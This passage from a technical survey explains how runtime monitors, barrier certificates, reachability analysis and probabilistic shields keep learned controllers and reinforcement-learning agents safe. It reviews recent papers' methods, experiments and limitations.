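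They describe the return rule as a heuristic that does not affect safety. That is true only if the switching rule also checks the main controller's first action after the return, and their printed decision logic omits this check. In the car example, h stays at 0.586 while the fallback brakes, so its rate of change is zero and the return rule is satisfied immediately. If the main controller then accelerated at 2 m/s² for one unchecked period, h would fall to about −0.79 and the car could no longer stop in time. Running the switching rule before each return prevents this and requires one more evaluation of a formula the monitor already has.

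Damare and colleagues mention a stricter return rule based on the fastest rate at which h could change anywhere within the limits. It would guarantee at least m periods without another switch, but might keep the slower controller running longer than necessary.

The system used its time under the fallback to retrain the neural network, with the fallback's actions as examples. When m was 2, the retrained network still failed in some of the states that had caused trouble before, but it failed in none of them when m was 3 or 4, which gave it more examples. The retraining did not affect the safety proof, which never relied on the network.

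### What it takes to build the rule

Much of the preparation work is finding the certificate. For the polynomial version, Damare and colleagues used sum-of-squares optimisation. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares, such as x² + (x − y)², can never be negative. The software searches for coefficients of h that allow the certificate's conditions to be written in this form, which proves that they hold.

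The search starts from a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls as the fallback brings the system to rest. The largest region this function encloses within the voltage limits already gives a valid certificate. The algorithm then enlarges the region step by step and lets its shape change. Each enlargement covers more of the recoverable states, which removes some needless switches. Engineers may have to try polynomials of several degrees before the search succeeds.

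The method works only if polynomials describe the system's behaviour. The droop controller's equations contain sines and cosines, but a standard change of coordinates turned them into polynomials without approximation. This may not be possible for other systems.

The neural certificate avoids the search over polynomials but needs a separate proof. The researchers trained a small network on sampled states, then used Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, to check whether the network met the conditions everywhere. If it did not, Gurobi returned a state where the network failed, which they could use to train it further before checking again. Until the check succeeds, the network is only an unproven certificate, and a monitor that relied on it would need extra checks at run time.

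The researchers also used a general-purpose optimiser in MATLAB to calculate λ and the margins at the limits. The margins were easy to calculate because the rates of change in their model were linear. The error bound, λ, is harder because it requires the maximum of a high-order derivative, which may have many peaks, and the optimiser can stop at one that is not the highest. λ would then be too small, and the proof would no longer apply. A deliberately generous bound is safer and easier to justify. In the car it moved the switch by one period, and with a fourth-order prediction on the microgrid even a bound many times too large might make no difference.

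Much of this work has to be repeated when the physical system changes. Each of the three microgrid configurations had its own polynomial, and adding a generator or replacing the fallback would require another. Training the neural controller took about two hours, and its owners can retrain it as often as they like without changing the monitor.

### Approximate models and changing modes

The original proof assumes that the system follows its equations exactly, which no real microgrid does. Damare and colleagues compared their equations with the more detailed simulator in 100 runs under the fallback. In the simplest configuration, the voltages differed by 0.2 volts on average. With all three power sources connected, they differed by 1 volt on average and by as much as 1.4 volts. In the test of conservatism, the monitor switched 2.3 volts below the limit. That margin may have been enough to cover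 the modelling error in those runs, but the proof did not guarantee it.

The journal version, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2025), extends the method to approximate models whose error engineers can bound. According to a talk abstract from Stony Brook University (2023), the definition of a certificate, the way engineers derive one, and the switching condition all have to allow for this error.

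Such an allowance makes the car switch to its fallback earlier. Suppose the brakes are sure to deliver only 4.5 m/s² instead of 5. The certificate becomes h = d − v²/9, which starts at 0.89 instead of 2. The prediction for the first period is −0.56, so the fallback takes over immediately. If the brakes in fact deliver the full 5 m/s², the car stops 2 metres short of the wall, just as it did with the crude error bound. Uncertainty about the brakes has the same effect as carelessness about λ, but removing it requires testing the brakes rather than doing more arithmetic.

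The other extension covers hybrid systems, which switch between modes that follow different equations. A battery, for example, behaves differently when charging and discharging. The earlier experiments kept the battery discharging in every run, because a prediction based on the discharging equations could be wrong if the battery started to charge. The 2025 version handles systems with several modes, including those whose equations are only approximate. In its simulations, the monitor still switched controllers only a few control periods before the violation on average. It also kept the microgrid safe under attacks on the neural controller, even when the monitor had only approximate equations.

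## Extra computation at run time, and models that may be wrong

The Taylor rule saves computation by predicting only a single number. A monitor that can use more computation for each decision can predict which states the system might reach. This can prevent needless switches and reveal that the certificate behind a rule that uses less computation is wrong.

### Enclosing every state the system could reach

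Reachability analysis calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in at a given time, provided the model is right. The set usually has a simple shape, such as a box with a lower and an upper limit for each variable.

Suppose the braking car is again 12 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, but its engine responds unpredictably, so its acceleration over the next 0.1 seconds could be anything from 1 to 3 m/s². At the next decision it will be between 10.985 and 10.995 metres from the wall, moving at 10.1 to 10.3 m/s. In the worst case, it will be 10.985 metres away at 10.3 m/s and need 10.61 metres to stop, so the main controller can stay in charge.

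Yang and colleagues run two checks of this kind in each period. The first checks that the system cannot reach an unsafe state during the period. The second checks that every state it could reach at the end of the period lies in the region that a barrier certificate proves recoverable. If either check fails, the fallback takes over. The first check covers the time between decisions, which the published proof of the Taylor rule covers only partly.

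Reachability analysis could in principle replace the certificate too, but it works badly over long time spans. Each box has to enclose everything that could follow from the previous box, including states the system can't reach, so the excess grows with every step. A state is recoverable only if the fallback keeps the system safe forever, and the boxes may grow too large to prove that. The computation also tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables. Both problems are much milder over a single period.

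The certificates in Yang and colleagues' two examples took less than two seconds each to find and check. For a water tank whose level must stay between 0 and 11, the certificate proved levels from 0.04 to 10.97 recoverable. In the other example, a car approaches a stop sign at position 11.3, but they had to place the sign at 10 to find a certificate, which makes the monitor more conservative.

*Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Johnson, Bak and colleagues, 2016) uses reachability analysis to let the main controller operate outside the region verified in advance. As Yang and colleagues describe the method, the main controller acts freely well inside that region. Near the edge, the monitor applies much the same test as for the two drones described earlier, checking that the fallback can bring the system safely back into the region, here within a fixed time. Johnson and colleagues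 showed that the calculation can run in real time on ARM processors and on Atmel AVR microcontrollers, which are small chips for embedded devices.

*Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains how to fit such a calculation into the time available. The monitor first uses long time steps, which give a loose enclosure. If time remains, it halves the steps and repeats the calculation to get a tighter enclosure. Every completed enclosure contains all the possible trajectories, so the monitor can stop after any pass and still be sound. A slower processor therefore causes more false alarms but no missed violations, as long as it can finish the first pass.

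### Proofs on demand

A region verified in advance may leave out many states that the fallback could handle. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, start with a small region and enlarge it only where the main controller's proposed actions would lead. When an action would lead outside the region, their monitor calculates what the fallback would do from there. If every possible run returns to the region, or enters a new set of safe states and stays there, the monitor adds these states to the region and allows the action. The monitor needs no new proof the next time the system reaches them.

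In one of their examples, a quantity must stay between −3 and 8, and the main controller tries to keep it as high as possible. The initial region runs from −1 to 2. When the main controller proposes an action that leads to 4, the monitor proves that the fallback could recover from there and extends the region. At 6 the proof fails, because the fallback would let the quantity keep rising past 8. The system can then search for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region, and add it to the fallback. Two "down" commands are enough, and after one more patch the region reaches 8.

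The researchers also tested the method on a simulated racing car. The monitor started with no verified region and used the fallback between 123 and 268 times in 15,000 control cycles, so the main controller was in charge for 98 to 99 percent of them. The researchers don't report the same figure for a fixed region computed in advance, so it isn't clear how much of the main controller's time in charge was due to the new proofs.

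To avoid a separate proof for every state, the monitor tries to verify a whole box around the new state. The size of the box affected how often it needed the fallback. With the smallest boxes, the monitor made 2,945 extensions and used the fallback 123 times. With boxes four times as wide, it made only 803 extensions but used the fallback 268 times, because a larger box is more likely to contain a state that the fallback can't handle.

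On a desktop computer, checking whether an action stays inside the region takes about 10 milliseconds, and a new proof takes up to a second. A car that makes ten decisions a second can't wait that long for a proof, so the fallback takes over, and the proof can run in the background for use on a later lap. The car also needs fewer new proofs as it drives more laps. When the researchers verified the centre of the track in advance, which took about 20 minutes, the number of new proofs settled at around 40 per lap, or about one in every 50 control cycles. Patching the fallback takes far longer. Simulating ten laps with patches took 4 hours for one track and 18 for another, so the researchers recommend patching before deployment.

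### Safe regions assembled from stored proofs

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, do all the proofs in advance but decide at run time which ones apply. Their robot must stay within one metre of a path. How far it can stray and still recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so they divide the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and compute a recoverable region for each. A region valid for every curvature would be the overlap of them all. Their monitor estimates which curvatures the robot could meet during a recovery and uses the overlap of only the regions for those curvatures, which is never smaller than the overlap of all the regions and is often larger.

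They also give the monitor a choice of fallbacks, and it allows an action if at least one of them could recover afterwards. They tested two fallbacks, one that drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, and one that drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers faster. In simulations with a steering fault, the monitor switched at an average of 0.44 metres from the path when it had both fallbacks, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when it had only one. Having both gave the main controller about a tenth more room, and the robot stayed within one metre of the path in all 1,000 runs of each set-up.

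Preparation took about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop. At run time, a decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average, and the slowest of 81,749 decisions took 4.13 milliseconds, well within the 50-millisecond control period.

But the guarantee did not hold on the real robot. The model ignores wheel slip and assumes the robot reaches any commanded speed instantly. Looking one period ahead is enough in theory, but on the real robot every set-up then broke the one-metre limit, and in one test the robot strayed 11.4 metres from the path. Looking ten periods ahead was enough with either fallback alone, but with both available the robot still broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions. Only a lookahead of fifteen periods, or 0.75 seconds, kept it within the limit in every test with injected faults.

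The rule was as fast as before, but its proof applied only to a robot that doesn't slip. The researchers chose the longer lookahead by trial, so the evidence that it keeps the real robot safe comes from tests. The monitor also relies on an estimate of the path's curvature, which they smoothed on the real robot to reduce noise. Smoothing can make a sharp bend look gentler than it is, and the monitor then calculates a safe region that is too large.

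### Verifying a neural certificate along the way

A certificate can also be wrong, especially if it is a neural network that nobody has managed to verify. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, explain why full verification takes so much computation. If a method checks 100 points along each variable, it must check 100⁶ (a trillion) points for a system with six variables. Checking a single path through the same space takes only about 100. Their monitor therefore verifies the certificate only in the region the system could reach soon.

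At each step, the monitor uses a model of the system and the limits on its control inputs to compute a set containing every state the system could reach within a chosen lookahead. If this set contains an unsafe state, the monitor finds the certificate's boundary, where its value is zero, and checks whether the certificate's conditions hold there. This check is manageable because the certificate is a type of network that divides the state space into pieces and is linear on each one. If the conditions fail on any piece within reach, the monitor raises an alarm.

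The monitor is sound if the model is right, each check finishes before the next observation, and each check looks far enough ahead. The lookahead must cover at least the time the fallback needs plus two observation intervals, one for the check to run and one for the wait until the next result. If observations come every 0.1 seconds and the fallback needs 3 seconds, each check must look 3.2 seconds ahead.

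The researchers tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another one, with a control period of 100 milliseconds. A standard verification tool had produced no result for one of their networks within two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even with a 20-second lookahead.

For a larger network that the tool had found faulty, the monitor raised an alarm in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. It raised none for two networks that the tool had verified. Some of the 181 alarms may have been false, because a flaw that the satellite could reach does no harm if the satellite never reaches it. The paper does not report how many of the runs would have ended in an unsafe state, so it gives neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate for failures.

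The monitor can detect a bad certificate, but it uses the model to predict where the satellite could go. If the model is wrong, the satellite may leave the region the monitor has checked.

### Betting against a certificate

In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid needing a model by tracking how the certificate's value changes as the system runs. Their certificates are for systems with random disturbances, and a higher value, B, means more danger. B must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most B's starting value, so a system that starts at 0.05 has at most a 5 percent chance of failure.

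A single rise in B doesn't prove that the certificate is invalid, because a random disturbance could have caused it. The monitor has to detect when B has risen too persistently for chance to be a good explanation. It does this with an e-process, a running score that is never negative and, if the certificate is valid, has an expected value of at most 1 no matter when you stop.

You can think of the score as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that B will rise. If the certificate is valid, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler can't expect to make a profit. At each step the monitor picks a stake λ using only past observations, then multiplies the score by

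1 + λ × (change in B).

If the designer allows a false-alarm probability of 5 percent, the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20. With the largest stake the method allows, λ = 1/B, the score grows and shrinks in proportion to B. If B rises by 20 percent at every step, the score goes to 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 and so on, and triggers the alarm at step 17, when it reaches 22.2. If B alternately rises and falls by 20 percent, each pair of steps multiplies the score by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so after 34 steps it drops to about 0.5.

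If the certificate is valid, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at 20 would have more than 20 × 1/20 = 1 on average, which these bets rule out. The limit covers the whole run, however often the monitor checks the score. A false alarm here means an alarm about a valid certificate, rather than one where no failure would have followed.

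The researchers' preferred version bets nothing when B has recently been falling, which preserves the score for later, and bets more when B has been rising steadily. They tested it on several simulated systems with a limit of 5 percent, running each benchmark a million times for 400 steps. The alarm threshold started well above 20, to avoid alarms from early fluctuations, and fell to 20 by the last step.

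- Two systems had valid certificates. In the first, the worst of 1,000 starting states led to alarms in 0.1 percent of runs. The second, an oscillator, never triggered an alarm.
- The researchers then added a disturbance to the oscillator from step 100 onwards, which made its certificate invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47 percent of runs, although none of them left the safe region. The monitor was right about the certificate, but as warnings of failure these were all false alarms.
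- A third system had a neural certificate that was invalid from the start. The score needed about 300 steps to reach 20, so runs of only 100 steps produced no alarms. Without intervention, 43 percent of the full-length runs left the safe region. Stopping the system at the alarm reduced this to 23 percent, so the monitor missed more than half of the failures.

They also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by a model that turns images and instructions into movements. Here they lowered the early threshold to catch faults sooner, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms to about 27 percent. None of the 30 runs without faults triggered an alarm. In 180 runs with faults, such as reversed commands or a constant push, the arm left its workspace 83 times without the monitor and 19 times when the monitor could stop it, a miss rate of 23 percent.

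In one run the alarm came at step 154, 52 steps (2.6 seconds) before the arm would have left. In most of the misses, the fault pushed the arm out within two seconds, before the score could grow enough to raise the alarm. A constant threshold would have left 40 failures instead of 19, and the high early threshold from the other tests would have left 65.

The monitor raised alarms in 137 of the faulty runs, and in at least 54 of those the arm would never have left the workspace. Stopping the runs prevented few task completions, because the faults had already ruined most attempts. The arm completed its task in 12 of the 180 runs without the monitor and in 10 with it.

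Evaluating the certificate and updating the score took only 0.43 milliseconds per step. But the certificate used 134 exact measurements from the simulator, and a real robot would have to estimate many of them. The e-process limits false alarms about the certificate, but it doesn't limit missed failures or how late an alarm comes.

### When a check runs out of time

Extra computation helps only if it finishes before the system needs the answer. The methods differ in what happens when it doesn't:

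| Method | Work per decision | Main assumptions | How conservative | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability for one period, plus a certificate | Enclose the next period and compare it with the certified region | Correct model, valid certificate, known action | Depends on the enclosure and the certified region | The guarantee lapses |
| Real-time reachability | Repeat the enclosure with shorter steps | Correct model, time for one coarse pass | Less so with more computing time | The last complete enclosure is still sound |
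| Proofs on demand | About 10 ms, plus up to 1 s for a new proof | Correct model of the system and fallback | Less so as the region grows | The fallback acts and the proof finishes later |
| Stored regions for several fallbacks | 0.028 ms on average | Correct model, known conditions ahead | Less so than one region for all conditions | The guarantee lapses |
| Run-time check of a neural certificate | Under 16 ms on average | Correct model, known input limits | More so with a longer lookahead | The guarantee lapses unless checks run in parallel with a longer lookahead |
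| E-process | 0.43 ms on the robot arm | Accurate state, no model | Limited false alarms about the certificate, unlimited misses | Alarms come later and misses increase |

Average times are weak evidence that a check will always finish on time. The satellite monitor has more to verify near the certificate's boundary, where a late answer is also most dangerous. The slowest decision on Jäger and colleagues' robot took almost 150 times as long as the average, and an even slower one may be possible.

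*WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* (Lübke and Schupp, 2021) addresses this by setting the precision of a reachability calculation according to the time left, so that engineers can calculate an upper limit on its running time. The lowest limit achieved on a small Infineon microcontroller was 32.9 milliseconds, which would fit within the path-following robot's control period but is ten times as long as the microgrid's.

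A monitor can also treat an unfinished check as a failed one and switch to the fallback. This is sound if the last completed check guarantees that the system will still be recoverable when the switch happens. A slow processor then reduces the time the main controller spends in control, but it doesn't make the monitor miss an unsafe situation.

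## Shields that restrict which actions are allowed

The switching rules in the last two sections work on continuous states and switch the whole system to a fallback controller. With a shield, the main controller keeps control, and the fallback is only a different action.

Researchers mainly use shields in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

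### From a model to a lookup table

Building a shield starts with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the system's states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each possible next state after each action. For example, a robot might share a 10 by 10 grid with one moving obstacle. A state consists of both positions, so there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 states. At each step, the robot moves one cell up, down, left or right, or stays still. At the same time, the obstacle does one of these five things, each with equal probability. They collide if they end up in the same cell.

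Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to turn such a model into a shield:

1. For every state s, calculate V(s), the lowest probability of failure the robot could achieve from there by always acting as safely as possible.
2. For every action a in that state, calculate the risk of taking a now and acting as safely as possible afterwards. This is the average of V over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities: risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′).
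3. Store the risks in a table.
4. At run time, look up the current state and permit the actions whose risk is no higher than a chosen limit.

Suppose the obstacle is directly to the robot's left and both are away from the walls. If the robot stays, there is a 20 percent chance that the obstacle moves into its cell. If the robot moves left, there is a 20 percent chance that the obstacle is still there. The obstacle can't reach the cells above, below or to the right of the robot in one step. A robot that avoids a collision now can keep avoiding a single obstacle forever, so V is zero for every state without a collision. The risk is therefore 20 percent for staying or moving left and zero for the other moves. With a limit of 5 percent, the shield permits up, down and right.

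Pranger and Könighofer's shield permits the least risky actions if none are within the limit. The shield can either show the agent only the permitted actions or replace a forbidden action after the agent chooses it. Replacement works with any learning algorithm, but it can bias what the agent learns, because the result comes from an action the agent did not choose.

The shield needs little memory or computation to run. A table with one bit for each state and action takes up about 6 kilobytes here, and each decision requires one lookup. Most of the computation happens beforehand, in calculating V. The usual method, value iteration, starts with V at 1 for failures and 0 for everything else, then repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of its possible next states. The values rise towards the true risks, so stopping early underestimates the risks and produces a shield that permits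 too much. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use a variant that produces an upper bound. Like the timer that rounds up, this errs on the safe side, though it may block some acceptable actions.

### Ruling out failure or limiting its probability

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Their shields permit an action only if the agent could still avoid failure forever from every state the action might lead to. Building such a worst-case shield requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

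*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) restates that worst-case shields are sound and never interfere with an agent that would have avoided every failure anyway. But these shields also block any action with even a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to an unavoidable failure. In a system where almost every action carries some risk, they can block most actions.

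Probabilistic shields instead allow actions with a small risk, as the 5 percent limit did, but they apply the limit to each decision separately. The risk in the table is calculated as if the robot will act as safely as possible after this action. The shield uses the same calculation at the next step, even if the robot has taken a risk every time so far. If each step offers a shortcut with a 1 percent chance of failure, a shield with a 1 percent limit permits it every time. After 100 shortcuts, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

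A robot's total risk can exceed the limit after just two decisions. Suppose, using numbers from an example by Heck and colleagues, that a robot's journey ends with a step that has an unavoidable 10 percent risk, and the limit for the whole journey is 20 percent. Before that step, the robot can take up to two shortcuts, each of which adds a further 10 percent risk. One shortcut brings the total to 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent, so the shield permits the first. At the second, the calculation again gives 19 percent, so the shield permits that too. A robot that takes both shortcuts fails 27.1 percent of the time.

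### Carrying a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues fix this by adding a number to the state, the probability of failure that the agent may still use up. With each action, the agent also assigns a budget to every state that might come next. The shield imposes two conditions:

- No state may get a budget below the lowest risk achievable from it.
- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the states, may not exceed the current budget.

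The robot starts with a budget of 0.2. A failed state needs a budget of 1, because failure there is certain. If the robot takes the first shortcut, the budget b for the rest of the journey must satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × b ≤ 0.2, so b can be at most 0.111. The second shortcut would need 0.19, so the shield blocks it. If the robot skips the first shortcut, it still has the full 0.2 and may take the second.

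The average budget never rises, and every failure has a budget of 1, so the probability of failure can't exceed the starting budget. (The certificates for systems with random disturbances in the last section rely on the same argument.) Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that when the risks are exact, the shield doesn't rule out the best policy (rule for choosing actions) among those that respect the limit. The shield requires a larger model, because the agent has to learn how to divide its budget as well as how to act.

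Heck and colleagues prove that a shield that only watches the agent's actions can't be both sound and free of needless interventions when the limit on the probability of failure is strictly between 0 and 1. In an example similar to the one in their proof, a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms. Each room has a safe action and an action that always leads to failure, and the overall limit is 50 percent. An agent that would take the unsafe action in only one room is acceptable, because it fails half the time, but an agent that would take it in both always fails. When the shield sees the agent choose the unsafe action in the left room, it can't tell what the agent would have done in the right one, so it has to either block some acceptable agents or let through an unacceptable one. The budget method avoids this problem by making the agent commit to a budget for each room before the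 coin lands. To take the unsafe action in the left room, the agent must give that room a budget of 1 and the right room 0.

Heck and colleagues also built shields that need no commitment:

- A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible wherever the shield couldn't see it. It is sound, but in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a worst-case shield.
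- An optimistic shield assumes the opposite. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and it can let the total risk exceed the limit.
- A constructed shield begins with only the safest actions and adds permissions from logs of earlier runs, checking each time that the worst permitted agent would stay within the limit. It was sound and considerably more permissive than the pessimistic shield, though it can need very large logs.

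A constructed shield must add permissions only after a run ends. If it added them during a run, it could allow reckless actions in whichever room the agent entered, and the guarantee would fail.

### What more obstacles cost

With three moving obstacles, the robot's grid has 100⁴ = 100 million joint states. A table with one bit per action takes about 63 megabytes, which many computers could store, and a lookup is still quick. The work needed to compute the table grows much faster than its size. Three obstacles can move in 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations in each state, so each pass of value iteration takes about 250,000 times as much work as with one obstacle. A fourth obstacle would multiply the work by another 500.

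A shield that checks each obstacle separately can leave the robot with no permitted action. Such a shield uses a table of 10,000 states for each obstacle and permits only the actions that all three tables permit. If the obstacles behave alike, one table is enough, and the shield consults it three times. The robot can have no permitted action when, for example, it is in the middle of the grid, with one obstacle diagonally up and to the right, another diagonally down and to the left, and the third directly to the left.

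| Obstacle | Actions the table blocks | Actions the table permits |
|---|---|---|
| Up and to the right | up, right | down, left, stay |
| Down and to the left | down, left | up, right, stay |
| Directly left | left, stay | up, down, right |

Each of the three tables marks the state as safe and permits three actions. Any two tables have a permitted action in common, but the three together have none. Every action now has at least a 20 percent chance of an immediate collision, and moving left has a 36 percent chance because two obstacles could end up in that cell.

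Each table is correct for its own obstacle, so the unsoundness comes from splitting the calculation to save work. A joint table would have included the danger of this trap in the risk of every move that leads towards it. To get that information from the separate tables, the designer would have to find every state where together they allow no action, then work backwards through the moves that could lead there. This would repeat much of the joint calculation that the separate tables were meant to avoid.

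### Leaving out detail

A coarser model, or abstraction, has fewer states because it leaves out some detail. Nothing is lost if that detail has no effect on safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield on a version of Pac-Man in which the agent collects coins in a maze while avoiding a ghost. A full state records which coins are left, so each coin doubles the number of states. The coins don't affect how the ghost moves, so the shield's model can omit them and needs only a little over 100,000 states.

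Merging states that differ in safety makes a shield either more conservative or unsound. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) simulated a car and reduced its continuous position and speed to a grid of 200 × 30 = 6,000 points. In every calculation, their method subtracts an allowance from the probability of staying safe, to cover states that lie between the points. A coarser grid has fewer points but needs a larger allowance, which makes the shield more conservative. Without the allowance, the shield would no longer be sound.

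A model can also leave out probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer can treat another moving object as an adversary that always makes the worst possible move, so the designer only has to specify which moves the object can make. The resulting shield is sound whatever the object does, but it keeps the agent further from the object than would be necessary if the object moved randomly.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

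An online shield calculates risks during operation, and only for the states the system could reach within the next few steps, instead of storing a table for every state. With three obstacles on the grid, away from the walls, two steps give at most 13⁴ = 28,561 combinations of positions, and three steps give 390,625. Both are far below 100 million, but the shield has to repeat the calculation as the system moves, and it doesn't account for danger beyond the last step it calculates.

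Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this matters. Their shields had a risk limit of 5 percent within the lookahead and learned the transition probabilities as the agent trained. In one simulation, called crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one on which it could slip into an unsafe state, then follows its choice for 100 steps. In another, gravity, it collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in. The results are averages over 100 repetitions:

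| Lookahead | Crossroads, unsafe episodes | Crossroads, reward | Gravity, unsafe episodes | Gravity, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 40.1% | 9.57 | 99.2% | 30.35 |
| 6 steps | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 steps | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 steps | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 steps | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 steps | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

At the crossroads, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead was no better than no shield. The agent still took the risky road and then could not turn back. In three other simulations, the lookahead made little difference. One of them, in which an aircraft avoids another plane, lasts only 20 steps, so looking further ahead adds nothing. A short lookahead works if the agent can always get out of danger quickly, but somebody has to show that this is true of the system.

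A designer can make a short lookahead sound by counting its final states as failures unless a separate proof shows they are recoverable, as with the verified region for the two drones. This makes the shield more conservative, because it blocks any action whose outcome it can't determine in time.

### One shield per agent

When several robots share a space, a central shield needs the position and intended action of every robot. A local shield uses only what one robot can observe. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) first works out which combinations of actions are safe, then gives each robot its own list of allowed actions such that every combination of choices from the lists is safe. If two robots are next to the same empty cell, either could safely enter it alone, but only one of them can have that move on its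 list. A robot that can't see the whole grid is also limited to actions that are on its list in every situation that fits its observations, and there may be none.

Yang and Yoshida tested two kinds of local shield on small grids with robots that chose at random from their permitted actions. Neither kind allowed a collision in any set-up, but both limited the robots' freedom of movement.

With two robots on a crowded 4 by 4 grid and no shield, 73 percent of runs ended in a collision, and both robots reached their targets in the other 27 percent. A very restrictive shield, which often kept the robots in place, lowered that success rate to 5 percent. A more permissive shield raised it to 93 percent when the robots could see two cells in each direction. When they could see only their own cell, the permissive shield left no allowed action at some point in 33 percent of runs, and the success rate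 was 30 percent. With three robots, each seeing one cell in each direction, it left no allowed action in 41 percent of runs.

These shields let the robots work without communicating, but they don't avoid the work of preparation, because the method builds one shield for all the robots together before splitting it up. The researchers tested the method only on grids of up to 5 by 5 cells.

### Shields for models learned from data

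Every guarantee so far assumes that the probabilities in the model are correct. If engineers estimate them from data, a point estimate can be dangerously optimistic. If a robot crosses a wet tile ten times without slipping, its estimated probability of slipping is zero, but a standard 95 percent confidence interval extends to 31 percent. After 1,000 safe crossings, the upper end is 0.4 percent.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses such intervals in place of single numbers. Its robust shield calculates each risk using the worst probabilities within the intervals, and it keeps a risk budget. If all the intervals contain the true values, the total risk stays within the limit. The designer chooses how confident to be that they do, and the paper uses 95 percent. The guarantee therefore combines a proof about the model with a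 statistical guarantee that the model covers reality.

The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action in three kinds of simulation. Shields based on point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit with small or moderate numbers of samples. The robust shields stayed within the limit but earned less, and with too few samples it was sometimes impossible to build one. With more samples, their rewards approached those of a shield that knew the true probabilities. The test of safety was fairly weak, with 15 evaluation episodes for each result and three repetitions, so the case for the robust shields rests mainly on the theorem.

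In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build a shield using intervals from a fixed dataset, for cases where trying out actions would be too dangerous or expensive. In most of their tests, the shield prevented the learning algorithm from settling on an unsafe policy. It also improved the average and worst results, especially when data were scarce. To keep the calculation manageable, the shield doesn't account for risks the agent has already taken, so it limits the risk in each state but not the total risk.

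Brorholt and colleagues instead collect the data while the agent learns. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. Their adaptive shield starts with wide intervals for these probabilities and recalculates the risks every 1,000 episodes. In the gravity simulation, with a lookahead of 100 steps, it reduced unsafe episodes from 99.2 to 4 percent, close to the 4.5 percent achieved by a shield that knew the true probabilities. But the agent's reward was only 8.27 with the adaptive shield, compared with 19.86 with the fully informed one.

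Recalculating the shield takes the most computation of any step in this method, and doing it more often doesn't always help. In a simulation where an ant has to get around a predator, updating the shield every 250 episodes led to an average reward of −10.74, and 9.7 percent of episodes were unsafe. Updating it every 1,000 episodes led to an average reward of 5.27, with 4.5 percent unsafe. In another simulation, with sinkholes to avoid, more frequent updates raised the reward.

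In the aircraft simulation, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3 percent of episodes, although the limit was 5 percent. The shield seldom found an action within the limit, so it mostly permitted the least risky ones instead. It also favoured a mediocre route that the agent had tried many times, because the intervals for less familiar routes were still wide, which made those routes look more dangerous.

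Hashimoto and colleagues learn a set of safe states, called a probabilistic controlled invariant set, rather than a table of risks. From every state in the set, some way of acting keeps the system inside it for a given number of steps with high probability. They tested the shield on a simulated car that has too little power to drive straight up a hill, so it must rock back and forth to gain speed without going too fast or leaving a marked stretch of road. All 30 training runs with the shield were free of violations, compared with 9 of 30 without it. However, 30 clean runs alone can't rule out a violation in up to about one run in ten.

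The theorem behind the method requires fresh, independently collected data to check each new set before the shield uses it. It does not cover repeated updates based on the same data, a version that Hashimoto and colleagues describe as a practical template.

### Whether shields slow learning

A shield can hinder learning because the agent can't learn from actions it isn't allowed to try. In the car experiment, one learning algorithm, SARSA, reached the top of the hill in 23 of 30 runs without the shield and in 20 with it, probably because the shield blocked some of the fast driving that the climb requires. But another algorithm, DQN, which uses a neural network, improved from 23 runs to 28 with the shield.

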